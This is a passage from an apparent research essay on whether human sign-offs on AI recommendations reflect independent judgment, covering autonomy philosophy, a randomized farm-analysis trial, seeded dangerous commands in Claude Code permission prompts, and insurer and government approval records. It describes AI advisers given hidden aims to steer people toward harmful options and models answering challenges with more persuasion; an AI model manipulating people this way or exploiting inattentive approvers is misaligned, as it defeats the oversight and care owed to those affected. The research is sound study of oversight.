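Applied to three different reviewers, the tests give roughly these results:

| Test | Approves a denial she thinks is wrong, because she fears discipline | Has come to agree with the AI after months of pressure | Relies on the AI because of good evidence, and can override it freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she identify with her choice? | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
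| Christman: would she accept how she came to it? | Fails | Fails if the history would dismay her | Passes |
| Oshana: could she decide otherwise? | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Westlund: does she answer for it? | Can pass | Depends on how deep her deference goes | Passes if she will defend relying on the AI |

The frightened reviewer can pass Westlund's test because she can answer for her choice by saying that she needed her job, even though she thought the denial was wrong. She can't defend the denial itself, so an auditor has to specify whether they are asking about her decision to click or her view of the claim.

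The theories differ most on the reviewer who has come to agree under pressure, and philosophers are unlikely to settle her case soon. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes how Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the same example, a woman living under the Taliban. Khader (2020) observes that feminist theorists don't share intuitions about autonomy under oppression. Some think a woman who endorses wifely submission after reflection shows that traditional lives can be autonomous. Others think any theory that implies this must be wrong.

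A regulator doesn't have to wait for them to agree. The sign-off exists largely to protect the patient, and a reviewer who wouldn't notice a wrong recommendation can't do that, whether or not she is autonomous.

Even a fully autonomous reviewer may not notice that a summary is incomplete. She can reason well from values that are entirely her own and still send the patient home too early. This is why Sharma and colleagues count inaccurate beliefs as a separate way of losing power over a situation, alongside inauthentic value judgments.

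### Paternalism and disrespect

Telling someone that her judgment isn't really hers can be insulting, and others can use the claim against her. Critics including Jules Holroyd object that theories like Oshana's permit paternalism (interfering with people for their own good). If a woman's circumstances alone can make her non-autonomous, others may feel entitled to ignore what she wants. In the claims office, a manager could create bad working conditions and then dismiss a reviewer's overrides by saying that people in such conditions can't think for themselves.

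Fear and habit push the reviewer towards approving, so an override she makes in spite of them is better evidence of her own view than an approval is. Doubts about her autonomy are therefore a reason to check her approvals, but not a reason for the manager to discount her objections. Checking her approvals isn't paternalistic, because it protects the patient and doesn't interfere with the reviewer's own life.

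The other complaint is that these theories deny people's agency. Uma Narayan warned against treating women who live under restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", because many of them know what they lose and gain by following those customs. The same caution applies to approvers. A reviewer who approves a denial but adds a note to help the patient appeal has weighed her position and used the discretion she has. Some philosophers reply that calling a person non-autonomous doesn't in itself disrespect her. They may be right, but an auditor can avoid the problem by reporting that the workflow doesn't secure independent judgments, which is a criticism of the insurer.

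*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that the debate about human oversight focuses too much on the operator. It gives equal importance to whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. For example, the patient's daughter can ask about the stairs even if no one has decided whether the reviewer is autonomous.

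### When deferring is her own decision

None of this shows that an approver should always think for herself. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz went further, arguing that following someone else's judgment can be a way of exercising one's own.

He was partly answering the anarchist Robert Wolff, who claimed that authority always conflicts with our duty to be morally autonomous. Raz's reply, the "service conception", is that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that are clearly part of it:

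- The person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority than by not following it.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority's directives come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

Raz was writing about commands, which give people reasons to act, but an AI's recommendation is closer to advice, which gives them reasons to believe something. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) draws this distinction before applying Raz's theory to government. The distinction may not matter much here, because Raz compared following authority to taking advice. He thought a person keeps her "ultimate self-reliance" in both cases because she uses her own judgment to choose whom to follow.

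The first condition can hold for some claims and fail for others. Suppose that 360 of the reviewer's 400 claims are routine and 40 concern patients who live alone. When she reads carefully, she is right about 85% of both kinds. The AI is right about 95% of the routine claims but only 60% of the others. She gets 366 claims right if she follows the AI on everything, and 376 if she follows it on the routine claims and judges the other 40 herself. At ten minutes each, those 40 take her six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves about 13 seconds for each routine claim.

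The reviewer easily meets the second condition. Raz included it because people have reason to shape their own lives, even if someone else would choose better. That reason applies to a patient deciding between surgery and rest, but much less to a reviewer handling a stranger's claim.

The third condition would exclude an AI that the vendor had trained to reduce payouts. The reviewer's reasons concern what the patient needs and what the policy covers, and that AI isn't designed to take them into account.

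Raz also thought that a legitimate directive *replaces* a person's own reasons. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members who accept the board's authority don't reconsider the ban each time they see an inflatable slide. If the reviewer treats the AI in this way on routine claims, her deference may be fully autonomous, but her 360 approvals are still nominal because they depend on her judgment of the AI rather than of any claim. The insurer can truthfully say that a person chose to rely on the system for routine claims, but not that a person assessed each one. A single well-documented decision to rely on the AI would serve patients as well as the 360 approvals.

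Raz's own reasoning may support less deference than complete replacement. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that outcomes are likely to be better if people have a *defeasible* habit of obeying the state, one they follow automatically but can break when something seems wrong. A reviewer with such a habit would quickly approve most routine claims but stop at a claim for a patient who still needed intravenous antibiotics, if the screen showed her that need.

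She also needs a way to know that the AI deserves her deference. In a 2006 article, Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects", and that the inquiry needed to establish it should suit the importance of the matter. Kirby notes that other passages in Raz's work suggest otherwise, but argues that Raz needs this condition if following authority is to count as relying on oneself. That seems right for approvers. A reviewer who follows an accurate AI without any evidence of its accuracy is just lucky that it is accurate. She would need recent error rates for each type of claim, from someone other than the vendor, and new ones whenever the vendor retrained the system.

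This also distinguishes the surgeon who relies on an AI overlay from a reviewer who would agree with anything. The surgeon can learn from trials how often the overlay is right, answer for her decision to use it, and stop relying on it if it conflicts with the biopsy.

Placani doubts that people can often know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions, partly because what counts as a right reason can be vague. If good clinicians disagree about whether a patient needs ten more days of rehabilitation, there may be no correct answer to measure the AI against. In that case, the approver can't justify deferring to the AI on the grounds that it is more accurate.

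Deference has drawbacks even when it is justified. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that Raz doesn't remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The reviewer uses her judgment when she decides to trust the AI on routine claims, and then stops using it on the claims themselves. After two years, her own accuracy on them may have fallen below 85%. If the same happens to all her colleagues, nobody at the insurer will be able to tell whether the AI still deserves trust, unless some of them keep judging a sample of routine claims without it.

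## Controlled experiments on how far approvers defer

Measuring how far an approver's sign-offs depend on the AI requires knowing what she would have signed if it had recommended the opposite. An insurer can't rerun a working day with the recommendations reversed, but an experimenter can approximate that comparison by randomizing the AI's recommendations.

*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports a trial in which Herdagdelen and colleagues measured this deference. Fifty analysts each carried out a statistical study with the help of an AI agent, a system that writes and runs code as well as giving advice. A coin flip determined which side the agent would take on each of several judgment calls. On four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected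 by chance. According to the paper, people usually assume that experts who work this way still make the decisions that matter.

### The farm trial

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. About 40% of the farms had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The board had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% gain in productivity but hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four choices before they could answer. The table shows how often they sided with the agent on each choice, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

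| Decision | The two options | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to bigger producers | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

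A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

The agent had hidden instructions to adopt the side chosen by coin toss, raise the matter when the analysis reached it, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly supported the other side. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

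### Why a coin flip can show who decided

Researchers who study automation bias usually give people a wrong recommendation and count how many accept it. That method needs a right answer, and the farm decisions didn't have one. Counting how often people agree with an AI also reveals little about how far they defer to it, because an analyst who agrees with her agent about yield per hectare may have preferred that measure all along.

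A coin flip has no connection with the farms, the data or what an analyst learned at university, so analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare should have started with the same opinions, on average, as everyone else. If they chose yield per hectare far more often, the difference must have come from the agent.

For a decision between options A and B, the effect of the agent's lean is

$$P(\text{analyst chooses A} \mid \text{agent favours A}) - P(\text{analyst chooses A} \mid \text{agent favours B})$$

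The effect would be 0 if the agent had no influence and 1 if it always got its way. If analysts side with the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, they choose A 86% of the time when it favours A and 14% of the time when it favours B. The difference of 72 percentage points matches the estimate Herdagdelen and colleagues report. According to 新智元, the 95% confidence interval is 60 to 83 points.

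A natural reading of the 72 points is that the coin determined 72% of the analytical decisions, and that the analysts would have decided the rest the same way whatever the agent recommended. This assumes that nobody goes against the agent just because it is the agent. Of every 100 decisions, 72 would then follow the agent and the other 28 would match the coin half the time by chance, for 86 agreements in total. The method gives only an average, so nobody can say which decisions the coin determined.

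The trial assigned the agent's side by coin flip, but in ordinary use its lean comes mostly from its training. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. If analysts defer to an ordinary agent as they did to this one, the vendor holds much of the real authority over these choices, even if no one there has ever thought about farms.

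An insurer could run the same test on its reviewers, using closed claims so that no patient's care depends on the result. It could give the same 100 claims to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and reverse the AI's recommendation on every claim for one group. If reviewers approve 85% of claims when the AI recommends paying and 35% when it recommends denying, the recommendation determines the decision on about half of the claims.

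A reviewer with very good reason to trust the AI would also follow many of the reversed recommendations, so the test can't show whether deferring is wise. The usual justification for deference, that the AI is right more often, is harder to apply to the farm trial. Neither option was more correct than the other, so an analyst who followed the agent only replaced her own preference with the result of a coin flip.

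### The final recommendation

After the four analytical decisions, each analyst recommended rolling the service out, ending it, or a compromise such as a one-year trial. The agent's lean on this question was also randomly assigned, but it had less effect. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, and 36% did when it opposed one. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the lean made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

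The analysts had little left to judge when they made their final recommendation, because they already had an estimate and the board had told them how large a benefit would justify the service. The agent had influenced how they measured the benefit, and that measurement mostly determined their advice. The coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure.

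Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. They found an effect of 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so it could easily be due to chance.

If the analyst's manager had to approve the final recommendation, she would be in a weak position. She could check that it followed from the estimate, and it usually would. She could also check the code for mistakes, but KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will miss this kind of influence, because neither option is an error. The hip patient's reviewers were in a similar position, but nobody withheld options from the analysts, who could have asked about the alternatives at any point.

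### Who changed their minds

KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that stage, so the agent didn't have to overcome their judgment. The agent also rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently.

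In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. According to 新智元, analysts switched sides in 60% of these cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a useful comparison because people sometimes change their minds without prompting. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent built what he had asked for, then argued against two of his choices. He replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

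Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

Expertise mattered more in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a company's data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less.

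These results are compatible. Expertise helps people recognise work that is wrong, and the hiring test had wrong answers. It may help them less in noticing that a reasonable choice was not their own.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After finishing, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 新智元 reports that analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had departed from it at least once, averaging 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100.

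The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so 新智元 goes too far in describing this as tampering with memory. The 15% figure doesn't show that anyone was hiding anything either. The analysts had to say why they chose an option, and the natural answer is a reason in its favour. Someone who picked up a good argument from a colleague might also give the argument without mentioning the colleague.

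The figure shows that a written justification is poor evidence of whose judgment it reflects. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully capture its influence.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The analyst who gave up his 40 minutes of planning may have found the arguments convincing, or he may have decided that two debatable choices weren't worth a dispute. No manager was counting his disagreements, and he controlled what went into his report. The trial therefore removed two things that can make a sign-off empty, the penalty for refusing and the lack of power to change the outcome, yet most of the choices still followed the agent.

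### The analysts who worked alone

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, and according to 新智元, 11 of them chose to work without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious errors of method or coding in the work of six of those 11 (55%) and three of the other 50 (6%). The analysts working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

These 11 people chose to work alone, so the comparison can't establish how much of the gap was due to the agent. They may have been less practised with modern tools, or less careful. But the gap is wide enough that it would be hard to argue that the other 50 should have ignored the agent. More likely, they received competent code along with someone else's judgment calls. An organisation that tracked only its error rate would notice only the improvement in the code.

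### How much weight the trial can bear

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but according to KIberblick they did so after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering late weakens the protection against researchers choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want. This hardly matters for the main result, since it's difficult to think of a reasonable analysis that would make a 72-point effect disappear, but it is more of a reason for caution about the borderline results on the final recommendation.

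The trial also used a single task with made-up data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An economist who had studied farms for a decade might already have had firm views on how to measure productivity and kept to them.

Another limit is that the agent was told to argue for one side. An agent without such instructions also has preferences, as its consistency shows, but it may not press them as hard, so its influence could be much smaller than 72 points.

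The trial understates the problem in another respect. Its coin flips pushed analysts in different directions, so their reports disagreed, whereas in normal use one model would push everybody the same way. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus if many teams use a model with the same default preferences. A board that commissioned three separate reports to be safe might get the same judgment call three times and take the agreement as confirmation.

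### A dangerous command among the prompts

The farm analysts were choosing between reasonable options. A sign-off more often exists to stop something that is plainly wrong, and Anthropic tested this too, with a much larger group. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked through coding sessions in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, one routine request for permission was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

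A seeded error is a known mistake placed among ordinary cases to see whether the approver catches it. In this experiment, the seeded errors were commands, and testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six commands that the check would have let through.

They also got worse over a session, as one would expect from approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The claims reviewer, at 72 seconds a claim, reaches her 50th recommendation after an hour and has seven hours to go. Her figures would differ because reviewing claims is different from reviewing computer commands, but there is little reason to think her reviewing wouldn't also get worse.

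Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random how late in the session the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these figures to justify its plan to make the automated check the default for most users instead of asking them, so it stood to gain if human approval looked bad. The farm trial raises less of this concern, since its main finding is awkward for a company that sells agents. There is no particular reason to doubt the count of 143, but the setting probably made it low. The code wasn't the testers' own, and they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and many may have assumed they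 were being judged on finishing the coding task. A developer with her own company's data at risk would have more reason to read the prompt.

Even if such a developer did three times as well, she would still miss most of the dangerous commands. Anyone qualified to do the work should have recognised the command on reading it, so the difficulty of the judgment can't explain the failure here, though it might in the farm trial.

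### Explanations, arguments and hidden aims

Other experiments vary what the AI tells the approver. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Lane and colleagues (2025) at Harvard Business School studied 228 evaluators who were screening early-stage innovations. Some evaluators received only the AI's recommendation, and others also received a written rationale. Although the rationale gave evaluators something to check, it made them more likely to agree with the AI and did not improve their choices.

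An approver can also question the AI. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied how business consultants checked answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. When the consultants challenged an answer or tried to verify it, the model often responded with more persuasion. A consultant who began with a doubt could therefore end up with a better-argued version of the original answer. That may be fine if the answer was right, but asking an AI to defend its recommendation is a poor substitute for looking at the file. In the farm trial, an agent that made the best honest case for a side chosen by coin flip won over most of those who disagreed with it.

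The farm agent had no stake in the answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI adviser works against the person it advises. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions, some financial, such as which product to buy, and others emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

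When the adviser had only the hidden aim, participants moved to a harmful option in about 61% or 62% of the financial cases, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral adviser (the paper gives two figures for each). In the emotional cases, the rates were 42% with the hidden aim and 13% with the neutral adviser. Adding the psychological tactics made almost no difference. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the later version estimates that the two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight.

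Most participants did not notice the adviser's hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, when the adviser had a hidden aim but did not use the tactics, 87% of participants called it helpful and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the adviser did use the tactics, 29% mentioned such signs, so the tactics, if anything, made people more suspicious.

For the claims office, the most relevant finding is that giving the AI an aim was enough to sway people. A vendor that trained its AI to reduce payouts wouldn't need to teach it flattery or false urgency. The system could recommend more denials and give its reasons, and reviewers might well regard it as a useful colleague. However, Sabour's participants weren't professionals, and they were making hypothetical choices about their own lives. A reviewer who knows the policy and reads the medical records is better placed to resist.

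### Working in a rush

Approvers would probably give time pressure as their first explanation for why they defer, but a clean test of it is surprisingly hard to find. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO put participants in the role of a physician during a pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, and someone had to decide who got the scarce hospital beds.

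Each participant worked with an AI agent in three ways. In the first, the agent gave information and advice, and the human made every decision. In the second, the human handed some patients over to the agent. In the third, the agent handled all the patients by itself after the human gave it instructions. Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and kept more closely to the ethical guidelines when they received advice or handed over only some patients. They reported less moral burden when the agent handled everyone.

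Patients arrived in a rush under all three arrangements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rush. Measuring that effect would require varying how fast patients arrived while keeping the arrangement the same. The study does suggest that, even under pressure, keeping a person involved in individual cases preserves something that instructions given in advance do not.

Van den Bosch and colleagues treat compliance with guidelines as weak evidence of human control, because a team can comply by coincidence. If the AI's advice follows the guidelines and the physician accepts all of it, the team's decisions will also follow the guidelines, though she may have contributed nothing to them.

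### When something real depends on it

Participants in all of these experiments had little to lose, and people might read more carefully if their mistakes had consequences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, tested a version of this idea in five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

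Access to the AI almost eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know", whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked. People with AI answered more questions, got about a third as many of them right as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Larger stakes would quite possibly help more.

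Professional pride isn't a reliable protection either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to support a general rule, and the tools have changed since, but the result counts against assuming that the best staff are always the safest. In another study, researchers showed estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices, and the agents anchored on those prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

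Experiments like these show that skilled people often adopt an AI's judgment even when nobody threatens them and they have the final say. A deployer therefore can't show that its approvers judge cases independently just by citing their qualifications and their power to override. However, the 72 points from the farm trial and the 13.6% from the permission prompts are not estimates for any particular hospital or claims office.

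These experiments could overstate or understate how much approvers defer at work. A radiologist who reads scans with the same system for three years has time to learn where it fails, unlike an analyst who uses one for an hour. The radiologist may also be sued if she misses a tumour. For both reasons, she will probably defer less than someone in a laboratory. A claims reviewer may defer more, because she has months of routine approvals behind her and a manager who questions her overrides, and the experiments include nothing like either.

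In real decisions, the consequences of a mistake may also fall on someone other than the approver. Marcoccia and colleagues made people more careful by rewarding them for being right. When the claims reviewer approves a wrongful denial, the patient bears the loss, and when she overrides a recommendation, she has to write to her manager. The stakes are much higher than in any of these experiments, but her own incentives favour approving.

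## Approval records from systems in use

Deployers usually have plenty of data on their own approvers, because the software logs every click. These logs cover cases with real consequences, which the experiments lacked. But nobody has reversed the recommendations or planted errors among them, so the logs are harder to interpret.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the approver accepts 970. Her approval rate is 97%. She may have rejected exactly the 30 wrong recommendations, in which case every outcome is right. She may also have rejected 30 good ones and accepted all 30 bad ones. If each case has only two possible outcomes and she catches $c$ of the errors, the number of wrong outcomes is

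$$(30 - c) + (30 - c) = 60 - 2c$$

where the first bracket counts the errors she missed and the second counts the good recommendations she overturned. She does better than the AI alone only if she catches more than 15 of the 30. If she catches none, 60 outcomes are wrong and people would have been better off without her. Her approval rate is 97% throughout.

An override rate can still show that an approver misses many errors if someone has measured the AI's error rate separately, because the errors she catches can't outnumber the recommendations she rejects.

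### What else a log can show

Time per case is mostly useful for showing that an approver didn't read a file. If a file takes at least three minutes to read and she had it open for eight seconds, she didn't read it. If she had it open for five minutes, she may have read it or been away from her desk. Averages are less informative than individual times. The claims reviewer's 72 seconds per claim would also be the average if she spent 12 minutes on every tenth file and approved the rest instantly. An auditor could check whether she takes longer over longer files. If a 60-page file takes her no longer than a two-page one, she is probably reading only the AI's summary.

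Written reasons are harder to use. The claims office requires reasons only for overrides. If the insurer required them for approvals too, the same sentence pasted 396 times would suggest that nobody was thinking. Varied, well-argued reasons would not prove that reviewers had thought for themselves, since most analysts in the farm trial repeated their AI agent's arguments. A reason is better evidence if it mentions something in the file that the AI's summary left out.

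Differences between reviewers can help show whether their judgment matters if the insurer assigns claims at random, because each reviewer should then get about the same number of bad recommendations. A reviewer who handles 8,000 claims in a 20-day month would make about 80 overrides at a rate of 1%, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than 18 or so. If one reviewer makes 20 and another makes 300, the patient's outcome depends on who opened the file, so somebody's judgment is making a difference, although the log doesn't show whose is better. If ten reviewers all finish the month with 78, 79 or 80 overrides, they are probably counting them to stay under a cap.

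An auditor can sometimes estimate how much an AI's recommendations affect reviewers' decisions without running an experiment. Suppose the claims AI scores each claim and recommends denying any that score above 50. Claims that score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so reviewers who judged them on their merits would deny them about equally often. If reviewers instead deny 15% of the claims just below the cutoff and 90% of those just above it, the recommendation determines the outcome in most cases near the cutoff, but this comparison doesn't show its effect on claims with much higher or lower scores.

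### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Some of the most detailed public figures on approvals come from Claude Code, the coding agent whose permission prompts featured in the test with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. About five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. Rejections of prompts seem to have fallen by more than half since then, from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic doesn't explain the change.

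The company thinks the 97% suggests that many users click reflexively. The paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which lends this some support. But there are other explanations for why people reject so many plans and so few prompts.

The most obvious explanation for high approval rates is that almost everything the agent asks to do is harmless. Anthropic's automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. If dangerous commands are that rare, a perfectly attentive user looking only for danger might approve more than 97% of prompts.

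Rejection also means something different in the two settings. A plan may contain a dozen choices that a user wants changed, so rejecting it can just be a way of asking for a revision. A command that runs some tests gives the user much less to dislike. Plans are written in ordinary language, while a command can be hard to read even for a programmer. Rejecting a command can also stall a task halfway through, whereas a user rejects a plan before the work has started. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with.

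It would help to know how often the same users reject low-risk and high-risk commands. An overall approval rate of 97% would look healthy if users rejected 1% of prompts to run tests and 40% of prompts to delete files on a shared server, but much worse if they rejected 3% of each.

Anthropic has published data closer to an outcome measure, showing how often serious harm got past the approver. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. However, an AI model graded the harm, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and people who approve manually may do different work from people who don't.

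Many users no longer see most of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These rules make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that still appear. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that would normally need permission, and a user's rules allow 600 without a prompt. If she rejects 12 of the remaining 400, her approval rate is 97%, but she has stopped only 1.2% of the actions.

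Not every such rule is a failure of oversight. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that full automatic approval becomes more common as people gain experience with the tool, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users are turning from gates into switches. Someone who writes a broad rule makes one decision to trust the agent with a class of commands, rather than leaving hundreds of approvals that others could mistake for separate judgments. That decision may still be a bad one. Anthropic says that many people set up blanket rules for convenience, and a rule that permits any Python program may allow much more than its author realises.

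### Seconds and targets at two insurers

Most other public evidence comes from cases that went wrong. According to Healthcare Dive, a lawsuit against Cigna alleges that an algorithm called PxDx picked out claims to deny and that Cigna's doctors then approved the denials in batches without opening patients' files. The suit draws on a ProPublica investigation, which found that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 requests in a single month.

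At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors read some files properly, at five minutes each, they could have read at most 1,200 in that time, or 0.4%. The medical director's figure is separate from this average. If she had spent 160 hours that month only on claims, she would have had 9.6 seconds for each. If these numbers are right, they are strong evidence that the doctors' judgment didn't depend on what was in the files. They aren't evidence that anyone threatened the doctors or reversed their decisions.

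Cigna disputes this account. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that PxDx was "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and that the press had grossly mischaracterised it (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). In court, the company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

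Cigna could be right that some claims are simple enough for a rule to settle. In those cases, neither a doctor's review of the file nor her signature would add anything. The plaintiffs say that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The headline about a partial win suggests that the case has gone partly Cigna's way, but NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal court in California allowed the class action to proceed on 31 March 2025. That ruling didn't establish that the allegations are true.

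Lawsuits like this one often cite successful appeals, another kind of record that is easy to misread. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal, and 40 of them win. If the appeals were decided correctly, 80% of the appealed denials were wrong. But the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, because nobody has examined the 950 unappealed denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 80%. But illness and confusing paperwork stop some people with strong cases from appealing.

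NaviHealth had a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. If that target applied to a case manager's combined caseload, a manager with 50 patients and an average projection of 20 days could go over the 1,000 projected days by only ten. One hip patient who needed ten extra days would use up that allowance unless another patient left earlier than projected.

The target may explain why actual stays matched the algorithm's projections, since staff had to make the projections come true. Without knowing about the target, a reader might have taken the match as proof of an excellent algorithm. Former employees' accounts of discipline suggest that staff were afraid to refuse, and some objections had no effect because physicians ended payment despite them. The company maintains that the tool is only a guide, and the lawsuit was still unresolved when Potter wrote about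 it in 2026.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported government figures showing that job-centre staff overrode the profiling algorithm in 0.58% of cases. If the algorithm had put 5% of people in the wrong category, staff would have corrected at most about one in nine of its mistakes.

The Polish government maintained that the profile was only advice and that staff made the decision. The 0.58% correction rate alone can't refute this, because a very accurate algorithm would also need few corrections. Working conditions cast more doubt on it, since overloaded staff probably didn't examine many profiles closely, and those whose managers discouraged overrides may have seen an error and left it alone. The rate doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal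 basis in 2018, and the government ended the scheme in 2019.

Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, estimates how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again. A police officer answers a questionnaire about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that influences how much protection the woman gets. Officers can override this level if the evidence warrants it. Spanish officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accept it about 95% of the time.

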